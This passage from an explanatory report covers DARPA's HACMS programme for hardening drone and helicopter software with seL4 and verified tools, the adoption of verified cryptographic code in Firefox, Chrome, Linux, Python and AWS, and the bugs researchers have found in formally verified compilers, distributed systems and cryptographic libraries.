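HACMS paired each open vehicle, which every researcher could study, with a restricted one, which only people connected to its owner could work on. The air team's open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter. Its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

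The toolmakers developed their methods on the quadcopter. Galois, a software company, designed programming languages. Rockwell Collins, which makes aircraft electronics, and the University of Minnesota built tools for analysing designs, and Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 group in Sydney, supplied operating systems. Boeing's engineers then applied these methods to the helicopter, with some help from the toolmakers. According to *SMACCM*, the Sydney group's project page, a ground team did similar work on a research robot and an army truck that carries heavy equipment.

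DARPA also hired a red team, a group of professional hackers who attack a system to test it. They had six weeks with the original vehicles and came back at the end of each of three 18-month phases. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because hackers could use them against many vehicles at once. The programme assumed an attacker who could not touch the vehicle but knew everything about it, so the red team received all the documents and source code. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the red team also took part in design meetings.

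By February 2013 the red team had taken control of every research vehicle. It shut out the quadcopter's operator in mid-flight and flew the aircraft itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's case study of the programme, *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

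### A map of permitted connections

Each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable and controlled its motors. The mission computer exchanged radio messages with the ground station and ran extra equipment such as a camera. Hackers who got in through the radio or the camera therefore had to go through the mission computer to affect the flight.

The rebuild started from a model of each aircraft in AADL, a language for describing a system's architecture. The model lists the components and their connections, but not the code inside each one. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built two tools to check such models.

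One of them, Resolute, checks the connections against rules that the engineers write. Here is a simplified rule for making sure that only authorised commands reach the motors:

```
x receives only checked commands if every connection into x
    carries sensor data, or
    is safe from tampering and comes from
        Decrypt, or
        a component that itself receives only checked commands
```

Suppose commands go from the radio to Decrypt, which rejects any that lack the right key, then to Validate, Control and the motors. The motors receive commands only from Control, Control only from Validate, and Validate only from Decrypt. The rule therefore holds, because every command that reaches the motors has passed through Decrypt. In one version of the model, a safety controller could send messages to the aircraft without going through Decrypt, and Resolute detected this bypass using the same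 rules.

The real quadcopter's model had seven times as many components, and some of its connections formed loops, so working backwards in this way might never end. The researchers instead identified the components a message could reach before passing through Decrypt, and showed that none of them had access to the motor controls.

The other tool, AGREE, checks how a system behaves over time. Engineers give each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. AGREE then tries to prove from these contracts that the whole system meets a requirement. If it can't, it may produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the requirement.

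On the helicopter, for example, a ground station needs control level 4 or higher to send navigation commands. The researchers expected to prove that the helicopter could never switch into its "manual waypoint" mode at a lower level, but AGREE found this counterexample:

1. A ground station with level 4 sends a command to switch modes.
2. The component that handles the command starts to carry it out.
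3. Before it finishes, the station gives up control and the level drops to 0.
4. The component finishes, and the mode changes while the level is 0.

The helicopter arguably did nothing wrong. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, suggests that the requirement was at fault, because the level that matters is the one when the command arrived. Another counterexample appeared only because the model let new messages overwrite old ones, whereas the real software queued them. The helicopter proofs also assumed that tasks never interrupted each other and that components correctly encoded and decoded the messages they exchanged.

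### Making the software follow the map

On the mission computers, seL4's integrity and confidentiality theorems ensured that components could affect each other only through connections that their capabilities allowed. Without that guarantee, a proof about the connections would be of little use, because the camera software might write directly to another component's memory.

The configuration had to set up tens of thousands of capabilities and kernel objects, and one mistake could open a path that the AADL model forbids. A tool called Trusted Build therefore generated the configuration directly from the model, along with the code that carries messages between components.

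Most of Trusted Build was unverified. The Sydney group's separate tool, CAmkES, could generate Isabelle-checked proofs as well as code. But its proofs about communication code covered only one kind of connection, and the argument from those proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal, as Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

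The strength of the seL4 proof also depended on the processor. The proof reached the C code for the type of Arm processor in the quadcopter's mission computer, but only the executable specification for 64-bit Intel processors. The helicopter's original mission computer had an Intel-type processor, so if Boeing kept that design, the helicopter's kernel had a weaker proof than the quadcopter's.

### Safer code for flying and for reading messages

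Isolation doesn't help if the flight software has exploitable bugs of its own. Galois therefore created Ivory, a language without the C features that cause many security holes, and a compiler that translates Ivory programs into C. Ivory has no null pointers and no arithmetic on memory addresses. Every array has a fixed length, and an index into an array of ten elements can only be a number from 0 to 9, so a program can't read or write past the end.

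This is a much weaker guarantee than functional correctness, because an Ivory program that turned the aircraft left when commanded to turn right would still compile.

Galois's programmers soon found that they were still writing C by hand to connect tasks, which brought back the risks of handwritten C. They spent about four engineer-months building an extension, Tower, which generates this code from a description of the tasks and the channels between them. Tower also produces an AADL model from the same description.

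The quadcopter's flight computer had no hardware for protecting one task's memory from other tasks, so the team couldn't use seL4. They instead used eChronos, a small operating system from the Sydney group, and relied on Ivory to keep tasks out of each other's memory. The researchers showed that the C code of eChronos had no undefined behaviour, but they proved its scheduling correct only in a model of the system. The helicopter's flight computer had to run VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. The builders accepted this because the mission computer stood between VxWorks and the outside world.

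A parser is code that turns raw input into data a program can use, and DARPA attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers. HACMS researchers used formal verification to show that their parsers behaved as intended on every possible input. They also proved that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors.

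### Keeping the old software

The air team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Boeing could not do the same for the helicopter, whose mission software alone had 87,000 lines. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* sets out a gradual method that Launchbury compared to strengthening an old building against earthquakes:

1. Move the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This adds no security yet, because everything is still in one place.
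2. Split the software into several virtual machines, with as few connections between them as possible.
3. Replace the most critical parts with new components that run directly on seL4. On the helicopter these handled communication, encryption and the management of the mission.
4. Work out how far to trust the whole system, given what each part could do to the others if hackers took it over.

The camera software stayed on Linux with its bugs unfixed. Hackers who took it over could send false data to the component that managed the mission, but that component checked the data before using it. The network code was also ordinary C. It handled only encrypted messages, so anyone who controlled it could disrupt communication but not forge a command.

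The method works best for properties that follow from how the parts are connected, such as the camera being unable to steer the helicopter. It is less suited to showing that the autopilot won't fly into a mountain, because that depends on what the autopilot calculates.

In the last phase the team added a geofence, a program that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the helicopter's geofence functionally correct. The finished aircraft were therefore a mixture:

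| Part | What supported it |
|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof, stronger on Arm than on Intel |
| Rules about commands and control levels | Proof about a model of the aircraft |
| Helicopter's geofence | Proof of functional correctness |
| Flight and communication code in Ivory | Generated C without memory errors, but mostly no proof of correct behaviour |
| Code connecting the components | Generated from the model, with proofs for some of it |
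| VxWorks on the helicopter | Isolation behind the mission computer |
| Camera software and Linux | Isolation by seL4 |

### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

The air team delivered the rebuilt quadcopter after 16 months, with almost all of its original functions. The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt it by radio and failed.

In the next, harder test, the red team received full administrator rights in the Linux partition that ran the camera software, as if it had already broken in, and could run any code there. During one quadcopter flight, the team attacked from inside that partition and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. After six weeks the team had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the rest of either aircraft.

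On 9 February 2017, Boeing's helicopter flew from Mesa, Arizona, with people aboard, during two staged cyberattacks. An infected maintenance device was meant to disable the camera, and malicious camera software to send the helicopter into airspace designated off-limits for the test. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but neither achieved its aim. DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls.

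In August 2021 DARPA let anyone at DEF CON, a large hackers' convention in Las Vegas, attack the quadcopter. DARPA had disabled its ability to fly to comply with safety rules. Visitors could break into the camera software, but nobody took over the controls, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The magazine called the cybersecurity software "unhackable".

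### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack shows only that the attackers didn't find a weakness in the time they had. The HACMS results are better evidence of security than most failed attacks because the red team had successfully attacked the original versions of the same vehicles, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for its failure. The team also had the source code, which real attackers often lack.

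However, the red team assessed the rebuilt aircraft only three times, once after each phase. If it had a 50% chance of finding a way in each time, it would still fail all three times in one case out of eight. The helicopter flight adds little evidence, because its attacks were planned demonstrations, not an open search for weaknesses. Air Force Magazine doesn't report how many people tried to break into the drone at DEF CON, or for how long. Nobody at the convention had a strong reason to use a valuable secret flaw on a grounded drone.

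The tests also can't show how much of the improvement came from proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and ordinary encryption alone would have stopped some of the attacks on it. The rebuild added encryption, safer languages, isolation and proofs together, and there was no comparison vehicle with the same design on an unverified kernel. The attack from inside the camera partition tested seL4's isolation most directly, but an unverified kernel might also have withstood it for six weeks. The proof itself is the best reason to expect seL4 to resist attacks for longer, because it covers attacks that the red team never thought of, as long as its assumptions hold.

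The red team's conclusion was more careful than the magazine's. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the team called the vehicles resilient to "most forms of attack" and reported no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed.

### Attacks that did not count

HACMS excluded attacks on the hardware, and its main threat model excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle. It also excluded radio jamming, since no software can get a message through a jammed channel. The builders could only specify what the aircraft should do after losing contact.

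False sensor data was another gap. The Resolute rule exempts sensor data, which reaches the flight software without going through Decrypt, so a false position reading would not break the rule. It could also defeat a correct geofence, because a geofence needs the aircraft's true position to keep it inside an area.

The builders deliberately did not defend against harmful commands from authorised users. They reasoned that the military may have good reason to crash its own drone, so the aircraft should carry out any valid command. If someone steals an operator's identity or takes over the ground station, the aircraft will carry out their commands too. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a common drone protocol that accepts a command to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. Such a message is well formed and has the right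 credentials, so HACMS's checks would let it through.

Amorim and colleagues propose combining seL4's isolation with a monitor that checks each command against extra rules, such as allowing the parachute to open only when the drone is not gaining height. seL4 stops hackers who have taken over the network software from bypassing the monitor. But someone still has to think of each dangerous command and write a rule against it.

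## How did verified cryptographic code reach browsers and operating systems?

In September 2017, Mozilla announced that Firefox 57, due that November, would contain formally verified code for Curve25519, a method that lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key. Mozilla believed no other major browser had verified cryptography. Google's Chrome soon had verified cryptographic code too, and such code now protects most web browsing.

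### Why cryptography suited proof

Encryption software relies on a small set of short routines called primitives. One might establish a shared key, another scramble the data and a third detect tampering. TweetNaCl, a complete cryptographic library, has 700 lines of C, less than a tenth as many as seL4. Being so small makes it much easier to verify, since proofs tend to grow with the square of the specification's size.

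Each primitive also has a published standard that defines the right output for every input. The seL4 team had to write its own specification, but a team verifying SHA-256, which turns a file into a 32-byte fingerprint, can start from a 25-page government document. In *HACL*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) condensed that document into 70 lines of logic, which they could also run on published test cases. These standards rarely change, because two computers that followed different versions could not read each other's messages. De Millo and colleagues' objections about informal requirements and constantly changing programs therefore have much less force here.

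Mistakes in this code can also do serious harm. Between 2016 and the paper's publication in 2017, the developers of the widely used OpenSSL library issued 11 security warnings about its core primitives. Six concerned memory errors, three timing leaks and two arithmetic errors. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could use one small arithmetic bug to recover a victim's private key.

Some primitives are easier to verify than others. Bernstein (2017), who designed Curve25519, said the curve's simplicity deserved much of the credit for the verified code in Firefox.

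### What the proofs establish

Proofs about cryptographic code usually cover three properties:

- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.
- **Functional correctness:** the code matches its specification, which here is the mathematical function in the standard.
- **Secret independence:** the instructions that run, and the memory addresses they use, do not depend on secret data. Programmers often call this "constant-time" code.

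Secret independence matters because a program's running time can reveal the secrets it handles. For example, if a program checks a six-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit, someone who can measure the delay learns how many leading digits were right and needs at most 60 guesses instead of a million.

HACL*, the library that Zinzindohoué and colleagues built, prevents such leaks by giving secret numbers a type of their own. A program can't convert a secret number into an ordinary one, use it to choose a position in an array, or test it with "if". To choose between x and y according to whether two secret numbers match, the programmer has to write something like this:

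```
mask = eq_mask(secret1, secret2)     all 1s if equal, all 0s if not
result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

The same instructions run whether or not the numbers match, but this doesn't stop an attacker who measures the processor's power consumption. The three properties show only that the code carries out the cryptographic method correctly and without certain leaks, not that the method itself is hard to break.

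### A missed carry

Curve25519 uses arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. These remainders have up to 77 decimal digits, too many for a processor to handle at once, so programs split each number into pieces called limbs. A common choice is five limbs of 51 bits, each stored in a 64-bit slot. The spare bits in each slot let a program do several additions before carrying from one limb to the next.

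Here is a smaller version, modulo 97. Each limb is a decimal digit in a slot that can hold 0 to 31, and if a sum reaches 32 the slot starts again from 0. A program adds four numbers without carrying:

```
                tens    ones
29                2       9
19                1       9
18                1       8
 8                0       8
correct sum       4      34      40 + 34 = 74
stored            4       2      40 +  2 = 42
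```

Three digits add up to at most 27, which fits in the slot, but four can reach 36, which doesn't. The program should have carried after the third number, turning 4 tens and 26 ones into 6 tens and 6 ones. Only 70 of the 10,000 combinations of four last digits overflow, so a hundred random tests could easily miss the bug. With real limbs, an overflow can be far rarer.

Experts make this mistake too. In a talk on their verified arithmetic, *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues quoted a developer's message about OpenSSL code that had several comments reading "doesn't overflow". The comments were wrong, and so was the first attempt at a fix.

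In HACL*, the function that adds two numbers requires each slot's sum to fit in that slot. The proof has to show that this condition holds at every call. In the example, the proof would fail at the fourth number.

A program can also omit the final reduction. When working modulo 97, it may store 2 as 99, since both leave the same remainder, but it must convert 99 back to 2 before giving the answer. In 2014, the cryptographer Adam Langley reported that his widely used Curve25519 code had skipped a step like this. He then looked into formal methods but gave up when he couldn't prove even modular addition correct with the tools he tried. Three years later, HACL* had a complete proof for C code closely based on his.

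### HACL*: proving first, then translating to C

The HACL* developers work in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They add a primitive in four steps:

1. They write the specification with ordinary mathematical integers, which can be as large as necessary. For one primitive, the arithmetic takes six lines.
2. They write a fast version in Low*, a part of F* that closely resembles C.
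3. F* checks that the fast version has all three properties. An automatic solver, Z3, does much of the work, and the programmers add hints where it gets stuck.
4. A tool called KreMLin, since renamed KaRaMeL, deletes the proofs and translates the rest into C.

The specification, code and proofs for SHA-256 came to 708 lines, and KreMLin produced 313 lines of C from them. An earlier Rocq proof about existing C code for SHA-256 took about 9,000 lines and did not cover timing.

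The shorter proof requires trusting more software, because F* relies on Z3's answers, whereas Isabelle rebuilds an outside prover's result through its own logical kernel. Zinzindohoué and colleagues list the F* checker, Z3, KreMLin and the C compiler as components that must be correct. They had proved on paper that KreMLin's translation method was correct, but they had not verified the tool itself. Users could compile the C code with CompCert, but the developers expected most of them to choose GCC or a similar compiler for speed.

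The proof also let the developers make the code faster by removing a few unnecessary carries from Langley's version, a change few programmers would risk in code like this without a proof. Removing them saved about 3,400 processor cycles per operation.

A full cryptographic library needs many versions of each primitive for different processors. EverCrypt, a larger verified library, combines HACL* with assembly code from the Vale project and automatically picks a version that suits the processor. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes writing the many remaining variants as often tedious, and presents ways to generate several of them from one piece of verified code.

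### Fiat-Crypto: one proof for many primes

Programmers traditionally write new arithmetic code by hand for each prime and each type of processor, and each version needs a new proof. In one project, multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 needed 27 times as many annotations as multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the method was the same. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) presented Fiat-Crypto, a system in which they proved the general method correct once in Rocq and generated the code for each prime from it.

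Take multiplication modulo 97 again. Let the first number have tens digit a₁ and ones digit a₀, and the second b₁ and b₀. The general method multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other and records how much each product is worth:

```
worth 1 each:      a₀ × b₀
worth 10 each:     a₀ × b₁  and  a₁ × b₀
worth 100 each:    a₁ × b₁
```

Since 97 = 100 − 3, every 100 can be replaced by 3 without changing the remainder. That leaves two lines of code:

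```
ones = a₀ × b₀ + 3 × a₁ × b₁
tens = a₀ × b₁ + a₁ × b₀
```

For 58 × 76, this gives 153 ones and 86 tens, or 1,013. The full product, 4,408, leaves the same remainder, 43. The code never divides, which helps with secret independence because many processors take longer over some divisions than others.

The general method works on lists of any length and for many primes. Given a particular prime and number of limbs, Rocq simplifies the method step by step until only arithmetic like the two lines above remains. This is called partial evaluation. Each step preserves what the method computes, so the original proof still applies.

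Up to this point, the numbers have no size limit. A separate compiler, also proved correct in Rocq, works out how large each result can be. With digits from 0 to 9, "ones" can reach 324 and "tens" 162. If the processor offers 8-bit and 16-bit slots, the compiler puts "tens" in an 8-bit slot, which holds up to 255, and "ones" in a 16-bit slot. A forgotten carry therefore can't silently produce a wrong answer. Finally, a simple program that hasn't been proved correct prints the result as C.

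The developers generated competitive code for 80 primes. They also produced the first fast verified arithmetic for P-256, the most widely used elliptic curve, whose prime needs a different reduction method.

### Firefox, Chrome, Linux and Python

Firefox 57 came out in November 2017 with HACL*'s Curve25519 code for 64-bit processors. Firefox 60 added ChaCha20, which encrypts data, and Poly1305, which detects tampering. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020) reports that Firefox later took its 32-bit Curve25519 code from Fiat-Crypto.

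Chrome uses BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL. BoringSSL adopted Fiat-Crypto's arithmetic for Curve25519 and P-256. In 2019, Erbsen and colleagues estimated that this code handled about half of all secure connections that browsers opened. Recent versions of Chrome had about 60% of the market, and 90% of connections used one of the two curves. The project's later talk, *Fiat Cryptography*, puts the figure at "probably over 95%". Both figures are the developers' own estimates.

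Verified code reached Linux through WireGuard, software for private network connections. *The Last Mile* (2019) lists WireGuard among the products that used HACL*, and WireGuard became part of the Linux kernel in March 2020. The kernel's portable Curve25519 code comes from HACL* on 64-bit processors and Fiat-Crypto on 32-bit ones. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, replaced most of its built-in hash functions with code from HACL*. Python normally calls OpenSSL for these functions, however, and uses the HACL* code only when OpenSSL doesn't provide them.

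### Amazon's proofs about machine code

HACL* and Fiat-Crypto both produce C, so a faulty compiler could still make the code incorrect or introduce a timing leak. Amazon Web Services avoids this problem in s2n-bignum, an arithmetic library for elliptic curves and RSA, an older encryption method. Its programmers write assembly code by hand and prove in HOL Light that the exact bytes the processor runs compute the right function. The proofs mainly assume that the specification, the formal model of the processor and HOL Light are correct, according to Amazon Web Services (2024).

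The library is part of AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library. Other parts of AWS-LC were verified with different tools. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by researchers at Galois and Amazon, covers AWS-LC's code for SHA-384 and for AES-256-GCM, a common encryption method. That code is identical to BoringSSL's. Amazon has since added a verified version of AES-XTS, another encryption method, for Arm processors.

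Amazon has also verified code for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Its slides from May 2026 list these proofs for ML-KEM, which establishes keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages:

| Code | Properties proved | ML-KEM proofs | ML-DSA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Memory safety and correct use of types | 191 | 193 |
| Assembly | Functional correctness, memory safety and secret independence | 36 | 27 |

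The numbers from Amazon Web Services (2026) make the C code look more thoroughly verified than it is, because its proofs rule out memory errors but not incorrect output.

### How much of each library has a proof

A large share of connections can depend on a small part of the code. In 2017, all of HACL* was about 7,000 lines of C, while OpenSSL had hundreds of thousands. A library the size of OpenSSL could adopt all of HACL* and still be more than 95% unverified.

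| Software | Main verified parts | Examples of what the proofs don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, July 2020 | Curve25519, ChaCha20, Poly1305 | P-256 and AES-GCM, both planned at the time |
| BoringSSL | Arithmetic for Curve25519 and P-256 | Handwritten code for greatest common divisors |
| AWS-LC | Elliptic-curve and RSA arithmetic, some AES and SHA code, ML-KEM assembly | Correctness of the C code for ML-KEM |
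| Linux kernel | Portable Curve25519 code | Almost all of the kernel |
| Python | Most built-in hash functions | OpenSSL's versions, which Python normally uses |

None of these proofs covers, for example, the browser code that decides which website to trust. Unverified code also shares memory with the verified routines, so a memory error there could expose a key that the verified code had handled correctly. Researchers have also reported defects in verified cryptographic libraries.

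The Fiat-Crypto developers wrote their own version of BoringSSL's greatest common divisor algorithm and proved it correct, but BoringSSL still runs the handwritten original, so the proof doesn't cover the code in use. *GCD* (2026) points out that a difference between the two could go unnoticed, and argues for verifying existing code directly. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used an AI system to verify the existing code of a Curve25519 library that Signal uses.

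### Why maintainers accepted it

Verified cryptographic code was often faster than the code it replaced, while switching to CompCert usually meant giving up speed:

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| HACL* Curve25519 in Firefox 57, 64-bit | 15,100 operations a second rose to 19,500 |
| Fiat-Crypto Curve25519 in Firefox, 32-bit | Nearly 10 times as fast |
| HACL* ChaCha20-Poly1305 in Firefox 77 | Twice as fast |
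| s2n-bignum Curve25519 in AWS-LC, on Amazon's Arm processors | 6,497 operations a second rose to 12,868 |
| Verified ML-KEM in AWS-LC, on Amazon's Arm processors | 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast |

The companies or their engineers measured all of these gains, mostly against their own earlier code, so the gains partly reflect how slow that code was. In 2017 HACL* matched the fastest C in OpenSSL but was up to 5.7 times slower than the best handwritten assembly. Amazon's results come from assembly, and the proofs mattered more directly to them. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) calls the result "fearless performance optimization". The company's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* describes using a program to rearrange ML-KEM's assembly instructions for speed, then proving that the code was still correct.

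Adopting the code also required little from maintainers. KreMLin keeps the original names and produces readable C, which mattered to a project like Firefox that reviews code before accepting it. Browser developers compile an ordinary C file and don't have to work with the proofs or install or learn F* or Rocq.

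## What has gone wrong in verified systems?

Researchers have found dozens of errors in software that came with a machine-checked proof. Most were in code that the proof did not cover. Others were in the specification or in the proof's assumptions about hardware and tools. One of seL4's guarantees also lapsed because nobody maintained the tool behind it. A faulty proof checker could accept a theorem that is false even though all its assumptions hold. That would be more alarming, but nobody has reported such a case for seL4 or CompCert.

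### Random programs against C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, with a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, they took that compiler to be wrong. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

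This works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more cases where compilers may choose between several results, and the programs Csmith generates must not depend on any of them. For example, if a program might read position 70 of a ten-element array, Csmith adds code that replaces the position with its remainder after division by 10.

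In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Some makers of safety-critical software turn off optimisation, but even with it off, Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM.

CompCert was not perfect either. Version 1.6 mishandled this function:

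```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1 for "true". The code CompCert generated returned 0 because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, and −1 as an unsigned number is over four billion. This bug and five like it were in unproved code that prepared the program for the verified passes. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover such conversions between types.

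Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of PowerPC processors. One instruction accepts offsets no lower than −32,768, but CompCert generated it with an offset of −44,432. The description omitted this limit, so the proof could not catch the mistake. The assembler did catch it and rejected the program.

By early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong code, even after the equivalent of one processor running for about six years. It had none of the optimisation bugs that the researchers found in every other compiler. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong code. Leroy replied that Csmith had still been useful because it had found cases where the new versions stopped with an internal error.

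The programs Csmith generated did not include text strings, fractions, recursion or several other common features of C, so these results provide little evidence of how CompCert handles those features.

### The unproved end of CompCert

Monniaux and Boulmé later examined every part of CompCert that its proof assumes is correct. They found no problems in the verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the compiler's last stage, where unverified code turns CompCert's internal list of instructions into text for the assembler.

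Some of these bugs were clerical. In certain instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, CompCert had printed the numbers in the wrong order. Nobody had noticed because the compiler uses these instructions only when a programmer asks for them by name. A more serious bug affected code that copies blocks of memory on four types of processor. CompCert incorrectly checked whether two values shared a register, and as a result it produced wrong code without warning.

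Other mistakes had done no harm yet. When a program calls a function, the processor may keep the return address in a register. On some processors, a few of CompCert's combined instructions overwrote this register, but in the formal description they left it unchanged. CompCert always saved the address in memory first on those processors, so nothing went wrong. Many compilers skip that step for functions that call no others. If a developer had added this optimisation to CompCert, the proof would still have succeeded, but some compiled functions would have returned to the wrong place.

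Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally use one to prove something false about CompCert. They also found no errors caused by the tool that translates CompCert's Rocq code into OCaml. They believed that researchers pay too much attention to such theoretical gaps, and that systematic testing of the printing code would have caught more real bugs.

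### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that it can survive a crash. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the data even when messages arrive late or not at all. These protocols are hard to program correctly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for errors in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

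| System | Code connecting it to the network and disk | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 errors in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang, and some could do worse. Verdi's servers used line breaks to separate commands, but did not stop a client from putting a line break inside a command. A client could therefore insert a second command, after which the server's replies no longer matched the requests. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data.

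One Verdi crash happened in code generated from the verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack, a limited area of working memory, while listing the missed requests. The theorem did not cover memory use, so the crash did not contradict it.

The error in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the server to discard duplicate requests. If a client asks a server to add one to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the counter should go up only once. IronFleet's code did discard the duplicate, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the altered program still passed verification.

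IronFleet's tools could also report success without proving anything. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the first summary line, which reported no errors even if the prover had crashed. The downloadable package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. Together, these faults meant the tool would accept any program, including one that asserted something false.

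The developers confirmed all the reported problems, though IronFleet's developers did not consider the missing requirement about duplicates a bug. They had known about it and understood their guarantee differently, so they added a comment to the code to clarify this. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee held if the network behaved as the proof assumed, and suggested ways to make the real network code behave that way.

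Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified systems, while a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The protocol result is still impressive, since the researchers were specifically looking for such errors.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

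In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi began publicly reporting flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells high-assurance cryptography. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports 13 flaws, nine of them in unverified code. One flaw mixed up the order of bytes and stopped some users of the messaging app Signal from decrypting messages. Another could let a counter overflow, making the library reuse a number that is safe to use only once.

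The other four were in the specifications and proofs. For ML-KEM, one specification contained a wrong constant and another left out a step that converts numbers back from a form used for fast multiplication. A proof about how the code packs data into bytes was false. For ML-DSA, the prover took as an axiom a wrong description of how certain Intel instructions multiply numbers, so proofs that relied on it were unsound, as some of the KSOS proofs had been.

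Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who also worked on HACL*, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He said that the company had always told users what it verified and what it assumed, but was now rewriting its documentation to be more precise. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, disputes this. The firm added the false axiom to its findings a week after Bhargavan's reply.

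The two sides may partly mean different things by "verified code", because a specification can be wrong even when the program is right. That distinction gives users only limited reassurance. A complete proof that correct code matches a wrong specification should fail, so if it appears to succeed, either the code is also wrong or someone assumed part of the argument without proving it.

According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen corrected two places on 4 March where its ML-DSA code broke the official standard. In one of them, a safety check on signatures had no effect. Cryspen's notice in the GitHub Advisory Database lists further repairs and credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems. Symbolic Software also complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Bhargavan later admitted to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning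 the public warnings about the flaws (quoted in flyingpenguin, *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*).

Kobeissi has a commercial interest in this criticism, because Symbolic Software sells security audits and has announced a library that competes with hpke-rs. But Cryspen's repairs show that at least some of the reports were right. He also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and in whether they automatically reran the proofs when the code changed.

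Work on the proofs for libcrux also exposed KyberSlash, a serious timing leak in several other implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor, according to Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. The leak came from dividing secret numbers.

### Secrets that leak through the processor

seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing. This matters because programs that take turns on a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Suppose a spy program runs before and after a mail program that uses a secret key:

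1. The spy fills the cache with its own data.
2. The mail program runs and looks up an entry in a table. Which entry it reads depends on the key, and loading it pushes some of the spy's data out of the cache.
3. The spy reads its data again and times each read. The slow reads show which part of the cache the mail program used, and so reveal something about the key.

Information can leak from a mail program to a spy program that never reads the mail program's memory, even when the kernel meets its specification exactly. Such a leak is called a side channel.

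Secret-independent code, like HACL*'s, prevents this attack, but programmers would have to write every program that handles secrets that way. Bhargavan also notes that checking source code can't rule out leaks that a compiler adds, or some attacks on the processor's inner workings. Careful programming also doesn't help if the mail program is malicious and uses the cache to send secrets to the spy.

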